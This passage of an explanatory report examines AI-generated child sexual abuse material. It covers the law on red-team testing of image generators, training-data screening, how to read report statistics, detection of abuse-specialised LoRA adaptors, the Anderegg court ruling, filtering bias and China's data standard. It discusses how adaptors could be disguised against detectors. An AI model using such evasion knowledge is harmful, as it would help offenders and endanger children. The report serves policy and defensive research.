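The testing defence is meant to let a government minister authorise particular organisations in advance to possess these generators for purposes such as finding out what a model can do. When ministers announced the plan in November 2025, they said that technology companies and child-safety charities could become "authorised testers" and check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. They also wanted testers to check safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

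Testing remains optional. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) welcomed the plan, but Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC told the BBC that it "cannot be optional" if it is to make a real difference. She wanted developers to have a legal duty to use the defence. Pixel Envy saw the same gap in Pfefferkorn's proposal.

The offence did not take effect when the Act became law and was still not in force in August 2026. Some audits that produce no pictures still need known abuse generators to learn from. Once the offence applies, a British researcher who keeps a collection of these generators will need authorisation or one of the other defences. If the government introduces the offence before the other provision, it could delay the safest kind of testing.

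### Arkansas, Washington and Germany

Arkansas's law against possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing. Mithani points out that this exception doesn't protect testers from federal law, which is stricter, so someone whose testing is legal under state law could still face a federal charge.

An assurance from the Justice Department wouldn't bind state prosecutors. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for a whole industry. A president could issue an executive order, but the next president could revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. One of those orders had led to a government report that called for more research on CSAM testing and noted the legal barriers to it. An act of Congress would be more durable, and could override state law if written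 to do so.

Companies can also face legal risk from what their users do. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, conclude that German criminal law gives model providers no safe harbour for CSAM that users generate, even if the terms of use forbid it. Such liability gives providers a reason to test more. But if testing is also a crime, they face legal risk whether or not they test, and their easiest response may be to block anything that looks remotely sexual.

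### Looking for abuse images in training data

Screening a training set for known abuse images raises fewer legal problems, because nobody has to create such images. Developers can usually do it by hash matching, as Thiel and LAION did. Meta's free PDQ system, for example, gives each picture a 256-bit code, or hash, that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. By default, it treats two pictures as a match if their hashes differ by no more than 31 bits. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends lists of known hashes from the IWF and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of abuse.

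Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* explains that federal law requires providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC, and that a company's own inspections can trigger this duty. But as Pfefferkorn has written, the law explicitly does not require companies to search for it. This is because, if the government compelled the search, a court might treat the company as a government agent and throw out the evidence on constitutional grounds.

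The law therefore gives companies a reason not to screen their training data. A company that screens a billion pictures may end up with thousands of reports to file and a record showing that it downloaded illegal images, while a company that never looks avoids both. Many companies do look, for reasons that include conscience and reputation. OpenAI told a US senator in a letter that it filters sexually explicit material out during training.

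Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim have introduced a bill to change this. According to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), it would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write voluntary guidance on screening datasets for known CSAM and direct the National Science Foundation to support research on better methods. Companies that followed the guidance would get limited protection from liability if their web crawlers had accidentally picked up illegal images.

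The bill addresses the right problem, since it would remove part of the penalty for screening. But it would not require anyone to screen, and it covers only known images. It also would not protect a tester who asks a finished model for illegal pictures, so it is no substitute for Pfefferkorn's safe harbour. The senators introduced the bill in July 2025, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

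Courts may also put pressure on companies to screen. A class action filed in 2026 alleges that xAI trained its models on abuse images. The sexualised pictures of children that Grok produced can't prove this, because a generator can combine innocent pictures of children with adult material. The plaintiffs would probably need xAI's training data or records to establish what it used. A judgment against xAI would make it riskier for other companies not to screen. Until then, a company's lawyers may worry more about the records that screening creates than about the risk of not screening, which is a further argument for a liability shield.

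### What 1.5 million reports measure

NCMEC received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. A WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, gives a 2025 figure of more than 1.5 million, over 22 times the 2024 total. This rise in reports does not necessarily mean a similar rise in AI-made abuse images.

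Most of the rise probably came from companies searching their training data. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had by then received more than a million AI-related reports for 2025, and that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned material it collected to train its models. The reported pictures were already on the web, and many may have had nothing to do with AI until Amazon downloaded them. Bloomberg also reported that Amazon had not told NCMEC where the pictures came from, which left the police with little to investigate.

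Companies that mainly check what their users do make far fewer reports. OpenAI made 947 in the first half of 2024. Runway, which makes a video generator, made 516 in all of 2025, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. One company scanning a web-sized dataset can therefore account for most of the national total.

Abuse may still have increased. If 90% of the 2025 reports came from screening training data, the other 150,000 would be more than double the total for 2024. The remainder would show no rise only if screening accounted for over 95% of the 2025 reports. "Vast majority" could describe either share, so NCMEC's total can't show whether abuse increased without an exact breakdown by source.

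The IWF's figures are smaller and easier to interpret, because its analysts assess the material. Between January and October 2025 it removed 426 pieces of AI-related material that people had reported, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the percentage rise in the government's factsheet implies about 13 the year before. The IWF actively searches for such material, so these counts also depend on its effort, but effort is unlikely to explain a rise from about 13 to more than 3,000. More people seem to be making AI abuse images, though the growth is probably much less than 22-fold. AI-generated material was still a small share of all CSAM in November 2026, according to Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026).

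Companies could be discouraged from searching for abuse images if finding more of them is mistaken for a rise in abuse. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from an industry group, warns that a company may report more failures because it has become better at finding them, and that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million. The group has written a standard form for reporting images that turn up in testing, which tells the recipient that there is no ordinary suspect or victim. A similar label on reports of material found in training data would make NCMEC's totals far more useful.

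Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, predicted that platforms would report every AI-made image they found, including lawful ones, and overload a system that was already receiving more than 30 million reports a year. Adding 1.5 million reports increases that total by about 5%. Even that increase could delay help for a child if investigators have to read the reports to learn that most contain nothing they can use.

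### Testing with lawful stand-ins

Developers can learn a fair amount about what a model can produce without asking it for an illegal image. Thorn's rule of thumb is that a model that can draw children and naked adults should be treated as able to combine the two. Testers can legally check each ability separately. In a small test by Kale and colleagues, image generators could draw blond people wearing glasses even though no training image had shown blond hair and glasses together.

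Thorn's test measures what a model could do in principle. It is less useful for checking the safeguards on a finished product, because a generator that fails the test might still refuse every illegal request. A company could test its prompt filter with the generator disconnected, so that no picture can result. But a filter that works on its own may fail as part of a product, for example when a user builds up to an illegal picture through several innocent edits. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that the law limits what testing can reveal, but maintains that stand-ins still give useful information.

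### Auditing a model without making a picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, have a method for a different problem, checking the small add-on files called LoRA adaptors. An adaptor changes what an existing image model draws, for example by teaching it a painter's style. Adaptors are easy to make and share, and offenders make ones that specialise a model in CSAM or in a particular child. The site CivitAI reports hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in one month. A company that hosts adaptors can't check them all by generating pictures, and doing so with an adaptor made for CSAM would be a crime.

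The researchers' method, Gaussian probing, starts by attaching the adaptor to its base model and feeding in random noise with no prompt. The model begins to remove the noise, as it would when drawing, and the software records activity in its middle layers. It never turns the result into a picture. It repeats this with fresh noise, up to 512 times in the CSAM tests, and averages the recordings:

Φ = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ) ÷ *m*

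Here *H* is the average internal activity in one run and *m* is the number of runs. Together, the averages serve as a signature for the adaptor. A simple classifier, trained on the signatures of adaptors whose purpose is known, then sorts new adaptors into ordinary, adult and CSAM.

The researchers tested the method on real CSAM adaptors, which they accessed through authorised organisations, and on about 1,000 ordinary and adult adaptors from CivitAI. It identified every CSAM adaptor.

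| Base model | CSAM adaptors tested | Found | Highest plausible miss rate | Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 8% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% | 4.2% |

The fourth column shows how much uncertainty remains after a perfect score on a small sample. A method that misses 15% of such adaptors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18. The researchers say they are not claiming near-perfect detection in real use.

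False alarms may be the bigger difficulty. Suppose a site receives 100,000 new adaptors for FLUX in a month, and 100 of them are made to generate CSAM. Even if the method caught all 100, it would also flag about 4,200 harmless ones, so only one flag in 43 would be right. A site would normally check a flagged adaptor by trying it out, which the law forbids. It could look at the adaptor's description and sample pictures, or pass the file to the police, who may not have time to check thousands of files. Some sites would probably delete everything the method flagged.

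The method does seem robust to rescaling an adaptor's weights. Adult adaptors on CivitAI tend to change the base model's weights more than ordinary ones do, and a classifier that reads the weights directly can rely on this difference. When the researchers rescaled the adaptors to remove it, the chance that such a classifier ranked a random adult adaptor above a random ordinary one fell from 92% to 83%. For Gaussian probing, that chance rose slightly, from 92% to 94%.

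WebWire's press release says the method determines whether a model can produce CSAM, but according to the paper it only detects adaptors trained directly on such material. The method isn't designed to catch two harmless adaptors that become dangerous in combination, or a company's general-purpose generator that can combine lawful elements into an abuse image. Pfefferkorn's argument for a safe harbour is mainly about those general-purpose generators, so the method doesn't undermine it.

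The British government's AI Security Institute has tried to do without abuse adaptors altogether. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, read an adaptor's purpose from its weights without running the model. In a simplified form, an adaptor's change to one layer of the model is

Δ*W* = γ*wa*ᵀ

where *a* determines which inputs set the change off, *w* is what the adaptor then adds to the model's activity, and γ is the strength. Someone who wants to disguise an adaptor can alter γ or choose a different trigger word, which affects *a*, but *w* has to stay much the same if the adaptor is to go on drawing its subject. So the researchers extract the direction of *w* from each layer and give only that to a classifier.

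They trained the classifier on harmless adaptors, using the apparent age of the people depicted as a stand-in for CSAM. It scored 0.993 at separating children, youths and adults, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a classifier would be legal to build almost anywhere. However, the researchers didn't test it on CSAM adaptors. Most adaptors that depict children are innocent, so a site would have to combine the age signal with one for sexual content, and nobody has measured how well that works.

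Users' descriptions of the adaptors they upload cannot replace screening or testing. Africa and colleagues collected 63,288 adaptors from a large hosting site and found detailed training records for only 21%. Uploaders can also give false descriptions.

### OpenAI's classifier

For pictures that aren't yet on any hash list, companies use classifiers that estimate how likely a picture is to be CSAM. Restrictions on access to abuse images make these classifiers harder to build too. Many developers train them on lawful stand-ins, such as separate signals for youth and nudity. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that these classifiers can miss abuse that doesn't fit the pattern, for example when the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit.

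In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier trained on real cases with NCMEC's help and offered it free to vetted organisations. It includes a signal for whether a picture may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that, on pictures uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abuse images. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right.

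Outside companies measured the classifier's results in different ways. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

OpenAI also published a detailed account of the classifier's performance, which is unusual in this field. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, found that the main signal caught only about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. If the test pictures are representative, the classifier is between two and a half and four times as likely to miss an abuse image of a Black child as one of a child from another group. Other suppliers' classifiers may have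 the same disparity or a worse one, but the suppliers don't publish the figures.

The project is evidence that a company can work with real abuse images under existing American rules if a hotline controls access to them. That arrangement suits a classifier, which only has to recognise existing pictures. It does not extend to testing a generator, because American hotlines have no authority to run such tests either. A developer could use OpenAI's classifier to check the results without anyone looking at them, but the generator would still have to make the pictures.

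## Whether synthetic abuse images replace abuse or lead to it

The case for banning wholly synthetic abuse images depends partly on whether they lead people to abuse real children or take the place of abuse. If they take its place, a ban might result in more children being abused. Little good evidence supports either claim, and most of it predates current image generators.

### What each hypothesis predicts

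According to the substitution hypothesis, fictional material reduces abuse. Someone with a sexual interest in children might use it as an outlet and become less likely to abuse a child. Fictional material might also undercut the market for real images, so that fewer people would abuse children to make them.

According to the escalation hypothesis, fictional material increases abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. People who watch a lot of legal pornography may get used to it and look for something more extreme. Others have long had a sexual interest in children, but conscience or fear of prison holds them back. They may try synthetic images because these seem safe, and gradually lose their inhibitions. In a British survey the researchers cite, 40% of adults either thought AI-made abuse images were legal or weren't sure.

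| What to observe | Substitution predicts | Escalation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The same people before and after they start using synthetic images | Less use of real images and fewer attempts to contact children | More of both |
| Places that ban synthetic images, compared with similar places that don't | More abuse after the ban | Less abuse after the ban |
| Newly made images of real children | Fewer as synthetic images improve | As many as before, or more |

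A randomized trial would be unethical because it would require giving people synthetic abuse images. The best feasible alternative is probably for researchers to spend years following people at risk of offending, starting before some of them use such images, and to compare those who do with similar people who don't.

Synthetic images could stop some people from abusing children and lead others to do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people start using the images. Without them, 200 of these people would have abused a child, and the images stop 50 of those. If the images also lead 1% of the other 9,800 to abuse a child, that adds 98 offenders, and the total rises by 48. The two effects would cancel out if that 1% were about 0.5%. In a survey of a few hundred users, 0.5% is one or two people, so even a representative survey of that size with honest answers couldn't show which effect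 was larger.

### National crime rates

The best-known evidence for substitution comes from Milton Diamond, an American sexologist who compared countries' crime figures before and after pornography became easier to get. In *Pornography, Rape, and Sex Crimes in Japan*, Diamond and Uchiyama (1999) found that recorded sex crimes fell between 1972 and 1995 while pornography spread. They used murder and non-sexual violence for comparison.

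The Czech Republic is more relevant because its change in policy also covered images of children. The communist government had banned nearly all pornography. After it fell in late 1989, all kinds of pornography became easy to buy, and possessing child pornography was not a crime for nearly two decades. Diamond and two colleagues found that reports of child sexual abuse dropped sharply right after the change, then rose for several years, with peaks in 1995 and 1998, before falling again. Reported rapes did not increase over the whole period, although robbery, assault and non-sexual murder did. Diamond's team thought that child pornography could substitute for abuse and suggested that artificial material might do the same without using real children.

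The main problem is that almost everything else in the country changed at the same time, including the police, the courts and the economy. Reports of child sexual abuse had also been falling since the early 1970s, for unknown reasons. Comparing averages before and after a date will show a drop in any series that was already declining. If reports fell by a steady 20 a year for 34 years, the average for the last 17 years would be 340 lower than for the first 17, even if nothing had happened in between.

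The figures also count only reported crimes. This matters especially for child abuse, since many victims say nothing for years, and for Japan, where most of the worst sex offenders go unpunished. In the Czech case, though, changes in reporting may strengthen Diamond's argument. After 1989, Czechs began to discuss sexual violence openly and set up organisations to support victims, which should have increased reporting.

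Nobody measured how many Czechs used child pornography, let alone whether those users would otherwise have abused children. Magazine sales show only that adult pornography spread. Czech crime figures would also exclude any child abused in another country to make images that Czechs viewed. With real images, that harm could easily outweigh any benefit within the country, though wholly synthetic images would avoid it.

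Kingston and Malamuth (2011), in *Problems with aggregate data and the importance of individual differences*, criticised the use of national totals in the Czech study and pointed to research on how pornography affects certain individuals. A total can stay flat while the material makes a small group more dangerous and a larger group slightly less so. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to either group.

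Some later evidence also fits substitution. Economists estimated that forcible indecency, which includes forced kissing and touching, rose by 16% in the long term after Japan introduced rules limiting young people's exposure to sexual material, while rape did not change. But those rules concerned fairly mild material, so the finding is weak evidence about abuse images.

Taken together, the national figures are a reason to doubt that easy access to pornography causes a large rise in sex crime. They can't rule out a half-percent effect like the one in the example above, and they don't cover AI-made images.

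### What users say about themselves

Surveys of people who look at abuse images seem at first sight to support escalation. Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, studied Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Three Tor search engines showed people who searched for abuse material links to self-help programmes and an anonymous questionnaire, which drew 11,470 responses.

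About 65% of those who answered the question said they had first seen abuse material before they turned 18, and half said they had first seen it by accident. About 62% had tried to stop, and 48% wanted to stop. Only 14% had sought help, and 3.7% had received any. In an earlier survey that Nurmi and colleagues cite, 42% of 1,546 respondents said they had tried to contact children online after viewing abuse material, and 58% feared that viewing it could lead them to sexual acts with a child.

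These alarming numbers don't show that the images caused the attempts at contact. Someone with a strong sexual interest in children is more likely both to look for images and to approach a child. To isolate the effect of the images, researchers would need a comparison group with the same interest who hadn't seen them, and a survey of people searching for the images can't provide one.

The respondents also chose to take part. Nurmi and colleagues counted over 12 million search sessions for abuse material on just one of the search engines between 2018 and 2023, more than 1,000 for every response. One person can account for many sessions, but those who answered are still probably a small minority. People who are worried about themselves may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire that appears beside an offer of help. Nobody can check the answers either. Many people would prefer to believe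 they found the material by accident, and someone who has contacted a child may not admit it even anonymously.

The survey is some evidence against the idea that abuse images are a stable outlet that leaves users content. Nurmi and colleagues found similarities to addiction, and people who viewed the material more often were more likely to seek help. However, almost all of this evidence concerns abuse images in general, most of which presumably show real children. Users who feel guilty about those images might not feel guilty about images of invented children, which is what worries Ó Ciardha and colleagues.

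Researchers have also looked for escalation earlier on, among people who watch legal pornography. de Roos and Willkomm (2026), in *Crossing the Line*, surveyed 228 men aged 18 to 35, many of them students. For each type of pornography, they calculated

escalation = how often he watches it × (4 − how arousing he finds it)

with both ratings running from 0 to 4. A man who watches something all the time and finds it not at all arousing scores 16. If he watches it just as often and finds it very arousing, he scores 0. The idea is that people who have become desensitised keep watching things that no longer excite them. Relative to how much the men watched, scores were higher for more extreme and niche material.

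But the formula doesn't measure change. A man who has watched the same kind of pornography for ten years without much enthusiasm scores high, while one who moved from ordinary to violent pornography last month and enjoys it scores low. De Roos and Willkomm acknowledge that curiosity could produce the same pattern, and that a definitive test would have to follow people over time.

Evidence about AI-made images is even thinner. The Australian Institute of Criminology's rapid review, *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*, covered research from January 2010 to March 2024 and found 33 empirical studies. All of them were about using AI to detect or investigate abuse, and none examined how offenders use it. This is partly because openly available image generators had existed for only about two years when the search period ended. Still, legislators who passed bans in those years had no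 direct evidence about how the images affect the people who use them.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues also cite an IWF finding that some forum users talked about giving AI-made images to people who had not offended, as a "gateway" to real ones. This shows that some offenders expect escalation and try to bring it about, but not how often they succeed.

The same researchers object to comparing synthetic images with the supervised supply of drugs to addicts. A clinic can control the dose, whereas someone with an image generator at home can make as many pictures as they like, including more violent ones than existing collections contain. This is a good argument against relying on unrestricted generators for treatment, but a much weaker one against a supervised trial, which the researchers don't rule out.

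### Harms that don't depend on escalation

A ban could be justified even if synthetic images never led anyone to offend. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe several other harms. Their term "AI CSAM" covers both edited photographs of real children and pictures of invented ones, and some of the harms apply only to the edited photographs.

| Harm | Does it apply to images of wholly invented children? |
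|---|---|
| Sexual images of an identifiable child | No, since the child is real |
| New images of known survivors | No, though the model may have learned from survivors' images |
| Sexual extortion | Rarely, because the threat usually needs the target's likeness |
| Grooming | Yes, if an offender shows the images to a child |
| Burden on investigators | Yes, if the images look like photographs |

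Images of identifiable children do the clearest damage. In one survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, one in ten minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. Victims of such images describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control, even when they know the picture is fake.

Survivors of past abuse face something similar. Even if police rescued a child years ago and hotlines have fingerprinted every known picture, an offender can train a model on those pictures and make new ones that match no fingerprint. The new pictures may also be more violent than the original abuse. The researchers suggest the pictures could distort survivors' memories of their own abuse, though they say it is too early to know whether this produces a different kind of trauma.

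Extortionists threaten to publish a sexual picture of a child unless the child sends money or real images. They used to need a genuine picture, but now they can fabricate one from an ordinary photograph on social media. Among reports of financial extortion in which analysts could identify the tactics, 11% involved fabricated images of the child. A picture of a child who doesn't exist would be of little use for this, because nobody would mistake it for the victim.

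An offender may groom a child by showing them sexual images to make abuse seem normal, and a synthetic image might work as well as a real one. But the harm comes from showing the image to the child, and a law can punish that without banning possession.

For wholly synthetic images, the most serious of these harms is the burden on investigators, which grows as the images get more realistic. Police who find a photorealistic picture of abuse have to work out whether it shows a real child who needs rescuing. If it doesn't, they have lost time they could have spent helping another child. Companies don't always label AI-made images when they report them, sometimes because they aren't sure and don't want to risk a real case being given low priority. Offenders can also use AI to edit real images, erasing details that would help the police find the victim.

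It is hard to say how much of this burden a ban on private possession would remove. A picture that never leaves its maker's laptop creates no work for the police until they search the laptop, and by then they usually have another reason to investigate the owner. Most of the burden comes from pictures that circulate, so the argument is considerably stronger for banning distribution.

### The Anderegg case

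American judges have had to decide how much evidence of harm is needed to justify a ban on invented images. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, issued the latest decision on 25 August 2026.

Judge Lee (2026) set out the government's allegations in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home. Prosecutors say he had installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop and used it to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring obscene material to a minor under 16. They concede that none of the images shows a real child.

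The appeal concerned only the possession charge. The full opinion, *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026), explains how four Supreme Court decisions affect that charge.

*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) began when police found three reels of obscene film in a man's house. The Supreme Court held that a state may regulate obscenity but can't punish someone merely for having it at home. The Court later adopted a test under which material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious value.

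*New York v. Ferber* (1982) allowed states to ban the sale of sexual images of real children whether or not they are obscene, mainly because making them involves abuse and circulating them prolongs the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this to possession at home. The Court reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect the children by destroying the market, not to control what people thought.

Congress then banned computer-generated images that merely appeared to show a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down that ban because the reasoning in *Ferber* and *Osborne* depended on real victims. The Court also rejected the government's four other justifications.

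The government had argued that offenders could use the images to seduce children. The Court replied that the state can't ban material for adults just because it might reach a child. The government also argued that the images encourage paedophiles to act. The Court found only a "remote connection" to actual abuse and said that a ban on this ground would need a much stronger and more direct one.

The Court used a version of the substitution argument against the government's claim about the market. If invented images were as good as real ones, it said, few producers would risk prison by abusing children. This makes sense for people who produce images for money, but not for someone who abuses a child anyway and records it, or for buyers who want an image because it is real. The government also argued that realistic fakes would make it hard to prove that any picture was genuine. The Court answered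 that a state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

In 2003, Congress passed a narrower law that covers obscene images of minors, even if the minors don't exist. Prosecutors used this law against Anderegg.

| Images | May the government punish distribution? | May it punish possession at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Real children | Yes (*Ferber*) | Yes (*Osborne*) |
| Invented children, obscene | Yes | Not in this case (*Anderegg*) |
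| Invented children, not obscene | No (*Free Speech Coalition*) | No (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The government had argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines. The judges thought Stanley's film reels almost certainly had too. The government also wanted to limit *Stanley* to obscene material depicting adults, but the judges read it as a decision about the home, not about what the films showed.

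The remaining question was whether invented images, like real ones, do enough harm to count as an exception. According to the opinion in Law.co, the government repeated the arguments about grooming, normalisation, the market and proof that had failed in 2002. The judges were bound by the 2002 decision. They noted that it had left room for evidence of a stronger link to abuse, but that the government hadn't supplied any.

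The judges looked at some of the research themselves and called the results "inconclusive". They cited a 2021 report by the US Sentencing Commission in which 43.9% of people convicted of possessing child pornography had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before the offence or at the same time. This figure doesn't establish that the images came first, and people the police catch may be more dangerous than those they don't. The judges also quoted the commission's 2012 finding that most research didn't suggest viewing child pornography causes sex offences in people without other risk factors. Neither report was about AI-made images.

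### What the ruling leaves open

The decision covers only Anderegg's possession of obscene images at home, which the prosecution said was all it would rely on for the possession charge. It does not establish a right to make AI abuse images. Anderegg still faces charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor, and could go to prison. The decision also does not affect edited photographs of real children, which the Supreme Court did not rule on in 2002, noting that they are closer to real abuse images.

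Other courts may be less sympathetic. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, which concerned anime images, the Eighth Circuit held that the Constitution doesn't protect obscene images of children, real or fictional. It relied on its 2019 decision not to strike down the provision used against Anderegg. The two courts don't directly contradict each other, because the 2019 case challenged the whole provision, while Anderegg challenged only its use against him for possessing images at home.

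Judge Lee wrote that the Seventh Circuit judges had "some concerns" about the lines the Supreme Court had drawn but weren't free to redraw them. In a separate opinion, joined by one of the other two judges, he asked the Supreme Court for guidance. He recalled that two justices had foreseen in 2002 that technology might one day make it impossible to prosecute people over real images, and wrote that some experts think that day may have come.

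Lee also raised an argument that the government had not made. If people want real abuse images, like those Thiel found in LAION-5B, to train better models, demand for synthetic images could increase demand for real ones, and the reasoning in *Osborne* might then apply. This argument is more promising than escalation in one respect, because it is about making the images and doesn't depend on predicting what a viewer will do. But Stable Diffusion's developers didn't go looking for abuse images, and a generator may not need them. Supporting the argument would require evidence that people are seeking out or producing abuse images as training material, and Lee accepted that the record in this case was too thin to decide it.

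Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, have since called on the Supreme Court to act. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the current scale of AI-made images at least justifies reconsidering the reasons the Court gave in 2002. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age*, wants the Court to clarify obscenity and child pornography law in light of generative AI.

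It's unclear whether the government has sought a further appeal. The usual 90-day deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case was 23 November 2026, but the Court can extend it, and a request for a rehearing would have delayed it.

If the question reaches the Supreme Court, the government would have a better chance with new evidence than with the arguments it made in 2002. It could count the prosecutions over real images that failed because the defendant said they were AI-made, or measure how many hours investigators spend looking for children who don't exist. Either would be far easier to collect than proof of escalation. This evidence would also show whether the problem comes from images people keep at home or from images they share, which the government can already prosecute.

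## Lost speech and political censorship

Filters aimed at abuse or weapons also remove lawful text, and a government can use the same methods against its critics.

### Who disappears from filtered text

People who write about a group, including its own members, often use the same words as people who attack it. "Dyke" is an insult, but some lesbians call themselves dykes, and histories of slavery use the word "slave". A filter that uses a word list blocks these words in every context, and a classifier may learn to treat them as signs of abuse. Either filter can therefore remove much of what a group's members have written along with the abuse aimed at them.

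Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tried to measure such losses. They surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data. They found no description of any approach for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

Researchers ran seven filters, five of them designed to catch harmful text, on samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of real people each one removed. They took each person's gender and origin from Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" group roughly covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

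| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used on C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering makes vulnerable groups less visible, but their figures show this clearly only for women. Origin had no consistent effect, and the C4 list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial men than of Western men. The losses are also small. By my calculation from their counts, the C4 list lowers women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, so their low share is due far more to the web itself than to the filter.

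The filters remove text about some groups of people at much higher rates than average. Among Western women, they most often removed text about pornographic actors, an occupation that wasn't among the five most common before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing some of this text may do no harm. It is harder to defend the Hatebase list for flagging "married to", which was one of its five most frequent matches.

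Different filters also remove different sentences. The profanity-check classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier labeled harmful. The other two filters selected for quality. The stricter one removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that the harm filters flagged.

The study covered only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, not words for whole communities or text in minority dialects, where losses could be larger. It also didn't test models trained on the filtered text, but Longpre's experiments suggest that such models would probably be worse at recognising abuse.

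### China's standard for training data

China has the most explicit official rule on what a training corpus may contain, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, translated by Georgetown University's CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), lists 31 risks that developers must look for. It classes eight as violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest include breaches of privacy, copyright infringement and unreliable medical information. Many democracies restrict some of the same things.

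A developer has to screen its data in stages:

1. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use the source.
2. After collecting the data, it samples each source again and applies the same threshold.
3. It filters everything that remains.

To check the result, assessors review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also use software to check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

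The 5% threshold can remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose a history website has 1,000 pages, and a censor would object to 60 of them because they discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The developer would have to reject the whole site, including 940 pages about other subjects. If the censor objected to only 40 pages, the developer could keep the other 960.

The standard also requires tests of refusals. A developer needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics, and the model's answers have to be acceptable.

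The standard is officially only a recommendation, but Tech Jacks Solutions explains that such standards become obligations in practice when regulators refer to them. China's binding rules, the Interim Measures of 2023, require any service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before release. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies are competing fiercely. But regulators do intervene in training data. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), the internet regulator reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using "questionable data sources" during a 2025 campaign.

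### Political censorship in Chinese models

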